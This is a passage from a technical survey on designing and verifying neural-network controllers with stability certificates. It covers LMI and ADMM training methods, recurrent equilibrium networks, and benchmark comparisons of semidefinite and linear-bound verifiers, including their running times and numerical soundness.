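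They also allow $V$ to depend on the hidden neurons' outputs, which makes it a different polynomial on each linear piece of a ReLU network. For smooth networks, they propose replacing $\tanh$ with $cv/\sqrt{1 + c^2v^2}$, which has a similar shape. Polynomial constraints describe this function exactly, so analyzing a controller that uses it requires no intervals or local sectors.

The main test is a plant with two states whose second state obeys $x_2^+ = 1.05\,x_2 + 0.1u$ with $|u| \le 1$, so no controller can return the state to the origin once $|x_2|$ reaches 2. A ReLU network with two layers of five neurons, plus two neurons for clipping, imitates a model predictive controller. After seven rounds, the method certified a region with a quartic boundary. This region is smaller than the set of states for which the predictive controller has a solution, but part of it lies outside that set, so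 the network provably recovers from some states where the predictive controller has no solution. The last round ended when the solver reported one of the programs infeasible at its numerical tolerance, although the previous solution would still have satisfied it in exact arithmetic. The paper gives no running times, so we can't tell how much more computation the better shape requires.

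## Designing controllers that satisfy the stability inequalities

So far, the controller's weights have been fixed before the analysis starts. If no certificate exists, the designer has to train another controller and repeat the analysis. Training under the stability condition would avoid this, but the condition is no longer an LMI when the weights are unknown.

### Unknown weights multiply the unknown certificate

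A linear controller $u = Kx$ already has the problem. For the plant $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$, the Lyapunov condition is

$$(A+BK)^\top P\,(A+BK) - P \prec 0 .$$

This is an LMI in $P$ when $K$ is known. When $K$ is unknown too, the two unknowns multiply each other. No rewriting in terms of $K$ alone can help, because the set of stabilising gains is not convex. Take two states, two commands and the plant $x(k+1) = u(k)$, with the gains

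$$K_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad K_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{bmatrix} .$$

Each gain brings every initial state to zero in two steps. Their average swaps the two state variables and doubles them at every step, so any nonzero state grows without limit.

Control engineers avoid this with a change of variables, $H = P^{-1}$ and $L = KH$. The Schur complement then gives

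$$\begin{bmatrix} H & (AH+BL)^\top \\ AH+BL & H \end{bmatrix} \succ 0 ,$$

which is linear in $H$ and $L$, and the gain is $K = LH^{-1}$. In the example, $H_1 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.05)$ works for $K_1$ and $H_2 = \mathrm{diag}(0.05, 1)$ for $K_2$. Averaging the $H$ and $L$ matrices, instead of the gains, gives a controller with off-diagonal entries of $0.19$, which is stable.

### The loop transformation

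*Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) extended this change of variables to neural network controllers of linear plants. Earlier work on training under convex constraints had set the lower sector slope $\alpha$ to zero, which cannot work for an unstable plant with a feedforward controller because the sector then contains the zero function.

They keep the local sector $[\alpha_i, \beta_i]$ of each neuron but split the neuron into a known gain and a remainder $\zeta_i$:

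$$w_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \beta_i}{2}\, v_i + \frac{\beta_i - \alpha_i}{2}\, \zeta_i, \qquad |\zeta_i| \le |v_i| .$$

For the loop $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) - \tanh(x(k))$ with $|x| \le 3$, the sector is $[0.332, 1]$, and the split gives

$$x(k+1) = 0.534\,x(k) - 0.334\,\zeta(k), \qquad |\zeta(k)| \le |x(k)| .$$

The state therefore shrinks to at most 87% of its size at each step.

In a larger network, substituting the split into the layer equations expresses the command $u$ and all the pre-activations $v$ as a matrix $\tilde N$ times $(x, \zeta)$. The next state and the pre-activations are then

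$$\begin{bmatrix} x^+ \\ v \end{bmatrix} = M \begin{bmatrix} x \\ \zeta \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{bmatrix} A & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} B & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix} \tilde N .$$

The remainders satisfy $v_i^2 - \zeta_i^2 \ge 0$. Adding these inequalities to the change in $x^\top P x$, with multipliers in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, produces the condition

$$M^\top \mathcal P M - \mathcal P \prec 0, \qquad \mathcal P = \begin{bmatrix} P & 0 \\ 0 & \Lambda \end{bmatrix} .$$

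This has the same form as the Lyapunov condition for a linear loop, with the neurons acting as extra states and $\tilde N$ as the gain. The same change of variables, $H = \mathcal P^{-1}$ and $L = \tilde N H$, makes it an LMI. The requirement that the certified ellipsoid lie within the state limits is also linear in the upper-left block $H_1 = P^{-1}$.

Some of the difficulty remains because the matrix $\tilde N$ is a nonlinear function $f(N)$ of the weights $N$. It contains products of weights from successive layers, and the sectors also depend on the weights. Most matrices $\tilde N$ also do not come from any feedforward network. For two states and two layers of 10 neurons, $\tilde N$ has 462 entries, but the network has only 130 weights.

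### Alternating between the data and the certificate

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce the commands of an expert controller. With $E(N)$ for the imitation error, Yin and colleagues minimise

$$\eta_1 E(N) - \eta_2 \log\det H_1 \quad \text{subject to the LMIs and } f(N)H = L .$$

The second term rewards a large certified ellipsoid. They use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), as Pauli and colleagues had done for Lipschitz-constrained training, and repeat three steps:

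1. Hold $H$ and $L$ fixed and improve the weights by gradient descent on the imitation error plus a penalty on the mismatch $f(N)H - L$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and solve a semidefinite program for the $H$ and $L$ that best balance region size against mismatch.
3. Add the remaining mismatch to a running total, which changes the penalty in the next round.

*Imitation Learning of Stabilizing Policies for Nonlinear Systems* (2021) compares ADMM with projected gradient descent on a related problem. ADMM generally performed better, and for linear controllers it reached a highly accurate solution in a few iterations.

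Yin and colleagues tested their method on three plants, using two-layer $\tanh$ networks. The first was an inverted pendulum, with a model predictive controller as the expert. The certified ellipsoid fitted tightly inside the limits of 2.5 radians and 6 radians per second. However, the certificate applies to a linearised pendulum, and at 2.5 radians (143 degrees) from upright, the true gravity torque is only 24% of the linear model's value.

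The second plant was a scale-model aircraft with a linear-quadratic regulator as the expert. Both trained networks had larger certified regions than the expert, and raising $\eta_2$ from 5 to 20 enlarged the region further but made the imitation visibly worse. The aircraft model is stable without control, so the networks may have gained their larger certified regions partly by steering less than the expert.

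For a car, raising $\eta_2$ from 100 to 500 increased $\det H_1$ from 543 to 663, which makes the ellipsoid's volume about 10% larger. The simulated motion moved further from that of the expert, an explicit model predictive controller, but the paper only plots this difference and gives no error figure. Simulating 500 steps took about 0.01 seconds with either network and 0.38 seconds with the expert.

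Yin and colleagues write that any converged solution gives a safe controller, but their runs stopped before $f(N) - LH^{-1}$ reached zero. Its norm was 0.17 for the pendulum controller, and 0.14 and 0.08 for the two car controllers. The certificate therefore applies to the matrix $LH^{-1}$, which differs slightly from the trained network's matrix, $f(N)$. A strict LMI tolerates some error, but the amount depends on its margin. Checking the final weights with the ordinary analysis LMI would show whether the certificate also applies to the trained network.

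### An unstable reaction-diffusion equation

Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning with Safety and L² Stability Certificates for Boundary Control*, applied the method to a plant with infinitely many states. A reaction-diffusion equation can describe the temperature along a rod that a reaction heats from within, and here the controller sets the temperature at one end. The profile is a sum of fixed shapes, called modes, whose amplitudes obey

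$$\dot z_n = (q - \lambda_n)\,z_n + \beta_n u, \qquad \lambda_n = \left(n - \tfrac12\right)^2 \pi^2 .$$

With $q = 24$ and no control, the first two modes grow and the others decay. The network receives only the amplitudes of the first two modes, but its command also excites the others, an effect called spillover that the certificate must bound.

Biazetto and colleagues report that all the conditions held with a required decay rate of 5. Lowering the rate to 0.01 gave a larger region, but the spillover condition failed. They then also gave the network the third amplitude and required a rate of 0.1, and they report that the conditions held with a large region.

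The spillover condition contains the sum of $\beta_n^2$ over all the neglected modes. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* gives $\beta_n^2 = 2\lambda_n$ for this rod, so the sum is infinite and the 2025 certificate does not hold as stated.

The later paper, from 2026, fixes this by dividing the energy of each neglected mode by $\lambda_n$. The sum becomes $\sum 2/\lambda_n$, which is 0.099 if the controller uses two modes and 0.067 if it uses three. However, the stability result then uses a weaker norm, which gives little weight to fine detail in the profile.

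The 2026 paper also checks the final weights instead of relying on ADMM's convergence as a proof. It recomputes the sectors, $\tilde N$ and all the inequalities for those weights, and certifies the controller only if the inequalities hold. Raising $\eta_2$ from 1 to 50 gave a larger region and a slower return to equilibrium. Evaluating the network took 8.33 microseconds on average, while the expert took 17.3 milliseconds, about 2,000 times as long, to optimise each command.

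### Recurrent controllers and projection

A controller with an internal state can remember past measurements, which helps when the sensors do not measure the whole plant state. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, use a recurrent implicit network. In discrete time, with measurement $y$ and controller state $x_K$, such a controller has the form

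$$x_K(k+1) = A_K\, x_K(k) + B_2\, y(k) + B_1\, w(k),$$

$$u(k) = C_2\, x_K(k) + D_{22}\, y(k) + D_{21}\, w(k),$$

$$w(k) = \varphi(v(k)), \qquad v(k) = C_1\, x_K(k) + D_{12}\, y(k) + D_{11}\, w(k) .$$

"Implicit" means that neurons may feed each other within the same time step through $D_{11}$. This makes design easier because, when the controller measures the full state, any matrix $\tilde N$ that the solver returns converts back into weights with no mismatch. Partial measurements require a further change of variables. The path $D_{22}$ from measurement to command also makes the global sector $[0,1]$ usable for unstable plants, but the linear part of the controller must then stabilise the plant by itself, because this sector contains the zero function.

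Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase a reward, without an expert, and a gradient step can turn a stabilising controller into a destabilising one. Projection replaces the new weights with the nearest ones that satisfy the stability condition. With $\mathcal P$ fixed, the Schur complement gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} \mathcal P & M^\top \\ M & \mathcal P^{-1} \end{bmatrix} \succ 0 ,$$

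which is linear in $\tilde N$. The nearest admissible $\tilde N$ therefore comes from a semidefinite program, which always has feasible points because the controller before the gradient step was one. Updating $\mathcal P$ between steps lets the admissible set move.

Shah and Cortés warn that adding such constraints to reinforcement learning could slow learning and limit what the network can express. But in a 2021 experiment, Gu, Yin and colleagues trained recurrent controllers with a projected policy-gradient method and reported that it needed fewer samples and reached higher final performance than the same kind of training without projection. A plausible reason is that the projected method spends no trials on unstable controllers.

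### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester used recurrent equilibrium networks, which have the same form as the controller above, to remove the need for projection. They parameterize these networks so that any parameter values give a contracting network, meaning that two runs with the same inputs converge to each other from any initial states.

A model with one state and no neurons shows how this works. Write it as $E\,x(k+1) = F\,x(k)$, pick any 2-by-2 matrix $X$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, and compute

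$$X^\top X + \epsilon I = \begin{bmatrix} h_1 & h_2 \\ h_2 & h_3 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad F = h_2, \qquad E = \tfrac12 (h_1 + h_3) .$$

This matrix is positive definite, so $|h_2| < \sqrt{h_1 h_3} \le \tfrac12(h_1 + h_3)$. Hence $|F/E| < 1$ and the model is stable for any $X$. Conversely, setting $h_1 = h_3 = 1$ and $h_2 = a$ gives $x(k+1) = a\,x(k)$, so we can obtain any stable model of this form if $\epsilon$ is small enough.

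With neurons and the inputs left out, the model is $E x^+ = Fx + Bw$ and $\Lambda v = Cx + Dw$. For activation functions with slopes in $[0,1]$, it is contracting if

$$\begin{bmatrix} E + E^\top - P & -C^\top & F^\top \\ -C & 2\Lambda - D - D^\top & B^\top \\ F & B & P \end{bmatrix} \succ 0 .$$

The designer again computes $X^\top X + \epsilon I$ from a free matrix $X$ and takes the model's parameters from its blocks. The bottom row gives $F$, $B$ and $P$, and the upper-left block then gives the symmetric part of $E$. If $D$ is strictly lower triangular, the diagonal of the middle block gives $\Lambda$ and the off-diagonal entries give $D$. The designer can train $X$ by ordinary gradient descent, without constraints or a semidefinite program.

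A contracting controller does not necessarily stabilise an unstable plant, since the controller $u = 0$ is contracting too. A classical construction, the Youla parameterisation, closes this gap, and Wang, Barbara and colleagues combined it with recurrent equilibrium networks in 2022. Take the plant $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k) + d(k)$ with an unknown disturbance $d$, and let

$$u(k) = -1.2\,x(k) + r(k), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad x(k+1) = r(k) + d(k) .$$

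The controller can recover each past disturbance as $d(k-1) = x(k) - r(k-1)$. If a contracting network computes $r$ from these disturbances, no feedback loop runs through the network, because $r$ does not influence $d$. The closed-loop system is then stable for every choice of weights.

This argument relies on the plant model. If the true coefficient is 1.3, the recovered disturbance contains an extra $0.1\,x$, which depends on $r$, and a network with a large enough gain could destabilise the loop. In this example, the loop is still guaranteed to be stable if the network's gain is below 9. A variant of the parameterisation can enforce such a limit.

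### What holds at each training step

| Method | After an intermediate training step | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for violating the condition | No guarantee | Needs a separate check |
| ADMM | No guarantee while weights and certificate disagree | Needs a check of the final weights |
| Projection with a semidefinite program | Every projected controller is certified | Certified |
| Direct parameterisation | Every weight choice is certified | Certified |

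Keeping the controller stable throughout training matters most when it learns on a real machine, where an unstable intermediate controller can do damage. A designer who trains in simulation can wait until training ends and check the final weights.

*LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) compares a penalty with an approximate projection. The network takes the plant's matrices and returns a certificate and a linear gain that controls the plant, which avoids solving a new semidefinite program for each plant. Its last layer moves the output towards the set of LMI solutions by repeatedly making the matrix consistent with the form of the LMI and replacing its negative eigenvalues with zero.

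They tested two-state plants with disturbances. The table gives the results for plants that were more unstable than those in training.

| Method | LMI violated | Unstable loop | Time per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 79.2% | 56.7% | 0.006 ms |
| LMI-Net, 500 iterations | 14.6% | 0.6% | 0.33 ms |
| LMI-Net, 4,000 iterations | 3.4% | 0% | 2.63 ms |
| Semidefinite solver | 0% | 0% | 5.07 ms |

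On plants like those in training, the penalty-only network violated the LMI in 46.6% of cases, although only 3.2% of its loops were unstable. Tang and colleagues prove that the iterations converge to a solution of the LMI, but this does not guarantee a solution after 4,000 iterations. One can compute the largest eigenvalue of the result to check it, and call the solver for the 3.4% of plants that fail. That would raise the average time to about 2.8 milliseconds, plus the time for the eigenvalue check.

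### Networks inside the plant model

The network may also be part of the plant model, with the controller still to be designed. Shah and Cortés consider

$$z(k+1) = \Big(A + \Psi(u) + \sum_j u_j G_j\Big)\, z(k) + \phi(u) + B u ,$$

where $u$ is the command at step $k$, the matrices $G_j$ weight the products of states with commands, and $\phi$ and $\Psi$ are trained networks with fixed weights. Incremental constraints describe the neurons. The bilinear terms become linear in the command with an uncertain coefficient, $z$, which the controller can measure and which must stay in a chosen set.

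The controller combines the state, the products and the plant networks' post-activations, each with an unknown gain. As before, multiplying the gains by the inverse multipliers turns the design problem into LMIs. The command appears on both sides of the resulting formula, so the controller has to solve an equation at every step. The LMIs guarantee that this equation has a unique solution.

The paper's example has four states and two commands, and its ReLU networks have two layers of 10 neurons. In simulation, the controller outperformed one that ignored the networks. The size of the certified region is unclear because the reported trace of $P$ (here the inverse of the Lyapunov matrix) is 0.1959. The region must fit in a ball of radius 0.08, which limits the trace to $4 \times 0.08^2 = 0.0256$.

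### Do the conditions restrict controllers too much?

Requiring stability is not in itself a serious restriction. In the Youla example, every controller that keeps the loop stable has the form $u = -1.2x + r$, where $r$ is a stable function of past disturbances, so the construction excludes only controllers that fail to keep the loop stable. A recurrent equilibrium network that computes $r$ is more restricted, because it must also have a quadratic proof of contraction.

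Some restrictions are chosen for convenience. Yin and colleagues set all biases to zero to keep the equilibrium at the origin, and call this "arguably an underuse" of neural networks. With $\tanh$ neurons, zero biases force the command at $-x$ to be the negative of the command at $x$, so the network cannot imitate an expert that treats left and right differently. The 2026 reaction-diffusion paper allows biases in the hidden layers and chooses the output bias so that the command is zero at the origin.

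A condition can also be too strong because it requires global stability. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for dynamics models in which a network $f$ defines $\dot x = f(x)$. Earlier models forced a learned Lyapunov function to satisfy $\nabla V^\top f \le -\alpha V$ everywhere. Such a model cannot reproduce $\dot x = -x + x^3$, whose trajectories converge to zero only if they start in $|x| < 1$ and diverge if they start in $|x| > 1$.

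Harting and colleagues instead impose

$$\nabla V^\top f = -\omega\,(1 - V^2) ,$$

where the network also learns $\omega$, which is positive away from the origin. The decay now fades as $V$ approaches 1, and the region of attraction is exactly the set $V < 1$. In the example, $V = x^2$ and $\omega = 2x^2/(1+x^2)$ satisfy the equation. Their final layer enforces it for every choice of weights by adjusting the part of $f$ along $\nabla V$. They prove that these models can approximate any sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium on its region of attraction. Hard stability constraints therefore need not limit expressiveness, provided that $V$ is flexible enough. The region is exact for the learned model, though, and may be wrong for the system that produced the data.

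Quadratic Lyapunov functions and quadratic constraints on fully known parts of the loop are the more serious limitation. Junnarkar and colleagues avoid both. They keep quadratic constraints only for uncertain parts of the plant, such as an unknown component with gain at most $\gamma$, and use $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN to analyse the known dynamics and the controller directly. Instead of a Lyapunov function, they use a storage function $V$, which may increase by no more than the disturbance supplies. $V$ is a quadratic function multiplied by a correction that a second network learns.

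Training starts from an LMI design and searches for states, disturbances and uncertain signals that violate the conditions, then adjusts the controller and $V$ to remove these counterexamples. The method writes the uncertain component's output as a direction times a size of at most $\gamma\|v\|$, where $v$ is the component's input, so the search covers only signals the component could produce. Training does not guarantee that the conditions hold, so $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN then looks for the largest level set of $V$ on which it can prove them.

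The certified regions were up to 78 times larger than those from an LMI method that Junnarkar and colleagues derived for comparison. This factor combines the effects of a trained controller, a more flexible $V$ and a different verifier, so it does not measure how much the quadratic constraints alone shrink the certified region. The verification leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, because $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proves strict inequalities and the two sides are equal at the equilibrium. A local quadratic certificate could cover that neighbourhood.

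## Measured conservatism, running time and numerical reliability

Junnarkar and colleagues replaced quadratic constraints with a verifier based on linear bounds for the known parts of the loop. Whether other designers should do the same depends on how tight and how fast each method is.

### DeepSDP against exact and linear methods

Fazlyab and colleagues measured conservatism and running time on random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output. For each depth from one to five hidden layers, they generated 100 networks and computed upper bounds on the output when every input lies between 0.8 and 1.2. They compared DeepSDP with a mixed-integer program that finds the true maximum, the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, and a linear-programming relaxation from 2018. The table gives averages.

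| Hidden layers | True maximum | DeepSDP | Earlier semidefinite relaxation | Linear relaxation | Time, exact | Time, DeepSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.04 s | 0.82 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 26 s | 8.3 s |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | – | 34 s |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | – | 79 s |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 | – | 165 s |

At two layers, DeepSDP's average bound is 24% above the true average, while the linear bound is 3.7 times the true average. At five layers, the linear bound is 14 times DeepSDP's, although it took negligible time to compute. The earlier semidefinite relaxation was faster than DeepSDP up to three layers and slower after that, taking 208 seconds at five layers. With a single hidden layer, the mixed-integer program found the exact answer in a twentieth of DeepSDP's time, so there was no reason to use either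 semidefinite relaxation.

The table doesn't show how loose the bound of 218.8 is, because it has no exact-solver results beyond two layers and no lower bounds, which a search for large outputs would have supplied. Some of the bound's growth with depth reflects growth in the true maximum, which nearly doubles from one layer to two.

The experiment is also limited by its random weights, since a network trained to resist perturbations tends to have narrower pre-activation ranges, which helps every relaxation. The paper does not give the layer widths. Fazlyab and colleagues found the neurons' ranges by interval propagation, which may have put the linear method at a disadvantage. A range that is too wide directly loosens the upper line of a linear relaxation, whereas DeepSDP uses the ranges only to sort the neurons. Part of the factor of 14 may therefore come from the intervals rather than the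 relaxations.

### Linear bounds since 2018

The linear column is also out of date. Current verifiers add the refinements described earlier, such as optimised slopes, cutting planes and case splits, and they tighten the hidden neurons' ranges together with the final bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank thirteen tools and place $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN first, as in 2025. None of the seven tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues published for the 2025 competition mentions semidefinite programming.

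The 2025 benchmarks went up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks perturb all 150,528 input values. The tools were run on problems of this size but may have proved properties only for much smaller ones. Other benchmarks used networks as small as those in most papers on quadratic constraints. One of these, with 275 parameters, concerns the stability of a controlled planar quadrotor inside a level set of a learned Lyapunov function. The $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN team reported that a new method for discarding parts of the search space can cut the running time on such problems by more than half.

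It would be more informative to rerun the DeepSDP table and allow $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN the same 165 seconds on each five-layer network. Khalife and colleagues' 2026 experiments on $\tanh$ networks give some idea of the likely result. Intervals from $\alpha$-CROWN, the version without splitting, were at most about 27% wider on average than those from quadratic constraints. That gap is much smaller than a factor of 14, though the networks and the activation function were different.

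### Reach-SDP against linear programming

Everett and colleagues built Reach-LP, a linear counterpart to Reach-SDP for feedback loops. It uses CROWN to bound the command below and above by affine functions of the state over the current set. To bound the next state in a given direction, Reach-LP replaces the command with whichever function gives the larger value in that direction. The result is affine in the state, and a linear program maximises it over the current set.

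The loop $x^+ = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, whose next state is $\min(x, 0)$, shows where this is enough. For $x \in [-1, 3]$, CROWN uses $x \le \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \tfrac34(x+1)$, so

$$\tfrac14 x - \tfrac34 \;\le\; x^+ \;\le\; 0 .$$

The left side is at least $-1$, and Reach-LP finds the exact interval $[-1, 0]$, as the semidefinite program did. For $x \in [-3, 1]$, however, CROWN chooses the lower line $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge 0$, because the interval extends farther below zero. This gives only $x^+ \le x \le 1$, although the true maximum is 0. Reach-SDP can use both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge x$, and proves $x^+ \le 0$. Optimising the slope, as $\alpha$-CROWN does, would also fix this case.

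The main comparison uses the five-step double-integrator experiment from the section on reachable sets, which has a ten-neuron controller and rectangular enclosures. The error is again the relative excess area over the smallest rectangle around the sampled states. A longer version of the paper, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), repeats the experiment with different numbers.

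| Method | Time, first version | Error, first version | Time, longer version | Error, longer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 s | 206 | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 parts | 347.14 s | 19.35 | 670.26 s | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 s | 848 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 parts | 9.87 s | 19.87 | 0.263 s | 34 |

Without splitting, Reach-LP is much faster than Reach-SDP but much looser. If only Reach-LP splits the initial set into 16 parts, it becomes the tighter method and still processes all 16 in less time than Reach-SDP needs for the whole set. In the longer version, Reach-LP's error is then 34, against 207 for Reach-SDP, and it takes less than a hundredth of the time. If both methods split, they have about the same error in the first version, but in the longer version Reach-SDP is clearly tighter and takes about 2,500 times as long.

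The longer version doesn't explain why Reach-LP's errors rose. One possible cause is the two extra ReLU layers used to model the actuator limits, because the longer version notes that relaxing these layers can add conservatism.

Two baselines in the longer version show how much it helps to analyse the controller and the plant together. The first bounds the commands with CROWN, then assumes any of those commands can occur at any state, and has an error of 654,556. The second is similar but bounds the commands by interval propagation over many small cells, and has an error of 70,218.

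Errors in the hundreds are less serious than they sound, because the controller drives the states towards the origin and the true set becomes tiny. In the first version, Reach-SDP without splitting still proved that every state reaches a square with side 0.5, so its last rectangle had an area of at most 0.25. An error of 206 then means that the sampled states fit in a rectangle with an area of about 0.0012 or less. Without splitting, Reach-LP failed to prove that every state reaches the square, but it succeeded with 16 parts.

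The factor of 2,500 between the running times of Reach-SDP and Reach-LP reflects their implementations as much as the methods themselves. Each Reach-SDP run solves 20 semidefinite programs, four per step, and each matrix has only about 15 rows. In the longer version each program took around two seconds, but a good solver needs a small fraction of a second at this size. Most of the time probably went into the modelling software that translates the problem for the solver. Reach-LP had the same problem at first. For boxes its linear program has a closed-form solution, and using that instead of a solver cut the time from 0.229 to 0.017 seconds without changing the computed sets.

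Software overhead doesn't fully explain the difference in running time. On a network with ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Reach-SDP took over 800 seconds and Reach-LP under 0.75 seconds. Reach-LP also took only about 25 seconds to compute boxes enclosing the states of a space-station model with 270 state variables and three commands. To produce the same boxes, Reach-SDP would need to solve 540 semidefinite programs per step, each with a matrix of more than 270 rows. But the paper plots only two of the 270 state variables and gives no error for this model, so it is hard to tell whether the boxes are tight enough to be useful.

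### Why semidefinite programs become expensive

For a network with $n$ hidden neurons and $n_x$ inputs, the DeepSDP matrix has $N = n_x + n + 1$ rows. Let $m$ be the number of unknown multipliers. An interior-point solver repeatedly solves a linear system with one equation per unknown. Building and solving this system takes, up to constant factors,

$$m N^3 + m^2 N^2 + m^3$$

operations if the matrices are dense. The number of repetitions is usually a few dozen, whatever the size of the problem.

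With a fixed number of multipliers per neuron, $m$ grows in proportion to $n$ and each step takes on the order of $n^4$ operations, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the work by 16. If every pair of neurons also has a coupling multiplier, $m$ grows like $n^2/2$ and each step takes on the order of $n^6$ operations, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the work by 64.

Memory can run out first. A network with 400 neurons has 79,800 pairs of neurons, and a linear system with one unknown per pair takes up about 25 GB even if the solver stores each symmetric pair of entries once. With three multipliers per neuron and no coupling, the system takes up about 6 MB. Fazlyab and colleagues used a computer with 8 GB of memory, so their tests with 400 neurons can hardly have coupled every pair. Yet they found coupling across layers most effective for deep networks.

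DeepSDP's measured running time grew a little more slowly than the formula suggests, roughly as the depth to the power 3.3 between one and five hidden layers. If this continued, a network with ten times as many layers as the largest one tested would take almost four days.

CROWN needs on the order of $\ell^2 k^3$ operations for $\ell$ layers of $k$ neurons, while a single step of the uncoupled semidefinite program needs on the order of $\ell^4 k^4$. CROWN also consists mainly of matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly. The chordal methods described earlier reduce the gap in running time for deep networks by replacing the large matrix with smaller ones. However, each smaller matrix still covers whole layers, so wide layers still require a lot of computation.

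### Network sizes in published experiments

Lan and colleagues certified 82% of cases on digit classifiers with about 10,000 neurons, the largest feedforward networks in the experiments covered so far. On networks with about 1,000 neurons, the same method raised the certified share from 35% to 70%. Size alone therefore does not determine how tight the bounds are.

The DeepSDP experiments went up to 1,000 neurons in one layer and 400 in four layers. The LipSDP experiments reached 3,000 neurons in one layer without splitting the network.

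Certificates for feedback loops cover much smaller networks. The quadrotor example in *Reach-SDP* has 70 neurons, counting the clipping layers, Yin and colleagues' pendulum and vehicle examples use 64, and the sum-of-squares experiments use at most 25. A controller that reads only a few states often needs no more neurons than that, but one that takes camera images as input would be far too large to certify with these methods.

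### From a solver's output to a proof

An interior-point solver works in floating-point arithmetic and stops when the constraints hold to within a tolerance, often around $10^{-8}$. Its answer may therefore violate the matrix inequality slightly, in which case it is not a valid certificate as it stands.

The $|x|$ network from the DeepSDP section shows why a margin helps. With the ReLU multipliers fixed at $\lambda = 1$, the matrix inequality for $f(x) \le d$ holds exactly when the input multiplier $\gamma$ satisfies

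$$\tfrac12 \le \gamma \le d - \tfrac12 .$$

Any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.501 works for $d = 1.001$, and a solver can easily find one. Only $\gamma = \tfrac12$ works for the tight bound $d = 1$, so a solver that returns $0.49999999$ has failed. An analyst who needs $d = 1$ has to round the answer to a simple fraction and check it in exact arithmetic. Otherwise it is easier to accept a slightly looser bound.

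When the input set is bounded, one can also repair an answer that is slightly wrong. Suppose the multipliers have the right signs, but the solver only achieved

$$M_{\rm in}(P) + M_{\rm mid}(Q) + M_{\rm out}(S) \preceq e I$$

for some small $e > 0$. The DeepSDP proof then gives $2(c^\top f(x) - d) \le e\,\|z\|^2$ instead of $2(c^\top f(x) - d) \le 0$. If $\|z\| \le R$ for every input in the set, a valid bound is

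$$c^\top f(x) \le d + \tfrac12\, e R^2 .$$

Interval propagation gives a suitable $R$. For the $|x|$ network, $\|z\|^2 = 2x^2 + 1 \le 3$, so an error of $e = 10^{-6}$ raises the bound by only $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$.

Stability proofs cannot be repaired this way, because an error of either sign decides whether $V$ falls or rises. The Lyapunov inequality is also homogeneous, so multiplying $P$ and the multipliers by the same small positive number can make any violation arbitrarily small. For example, the loop $x^+ = 1.2\,x$ is unstable, and proving it stable with $V = p x^2$ would require both $p > 0$ and $0.44\,p < 0$, which is impossible. But $p = 10^{-8}$ violates the second condition by only $4.4 \times 10^{-9}$, so a solver with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ would report success. Requiring $P \succeq I$, which here means $p \ge 1$, prevents this because the violation is then at least $0.44$.

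Checking a finished certificate takes much less computation than finding one. The checker sets any slightly negative multiplier to zero, rebuilds the matrix from the network's weights using interval arithmetic to track rounding, and proves that the matrix is negative definite. This proof doesn't rely on the solver's own report, so it holds however the solver found its answer.

For small matrices, exact rational arithmetic settles the last step, because every floating-point weight is a fraction. For larger ones, a Cholesky factorisation is enough. It writes a positive definite matrix as $R^\top R$ with $R$ triangular, and fails if a pivot is not positive. Rounding errors can make it succeed on a matrix that is not positive definite, but only if that matrix is within a known distance of one that is. If one first subtracts a multiple of the identity larger than that distance, success proves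 that the original matrix is positive definite. For 403 rows and a trace of one million, subtracting about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ times the identity is sufficient in double precision, and the factorisation takes milliseconds.

The false certificates from LipSDP with coupling came from an invalid constraint rather than from rounding, so solving the same program in exact arithmetic would have given the same wrong answer. Evaluating each constraint at many random inputs before using it is a better safeguard. ACT, one of the competition tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, does something similar for linear bounds. It compares sampled runs of the network with the computed bounds to detect unsound code.

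Fast linear verifiers also have rounding errors. According to Kaulen and colleagues, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. PyRAT, which came third in both years, is the only one of the seven tools in 2025 described as sound under floating-point arithmetic.

The competition also had to change its rules for counterexamples. Before 2026, a counterexample could violate the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both be counted as correct. Now the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output satisfies the unsafe condition only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool keeps its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved safety.

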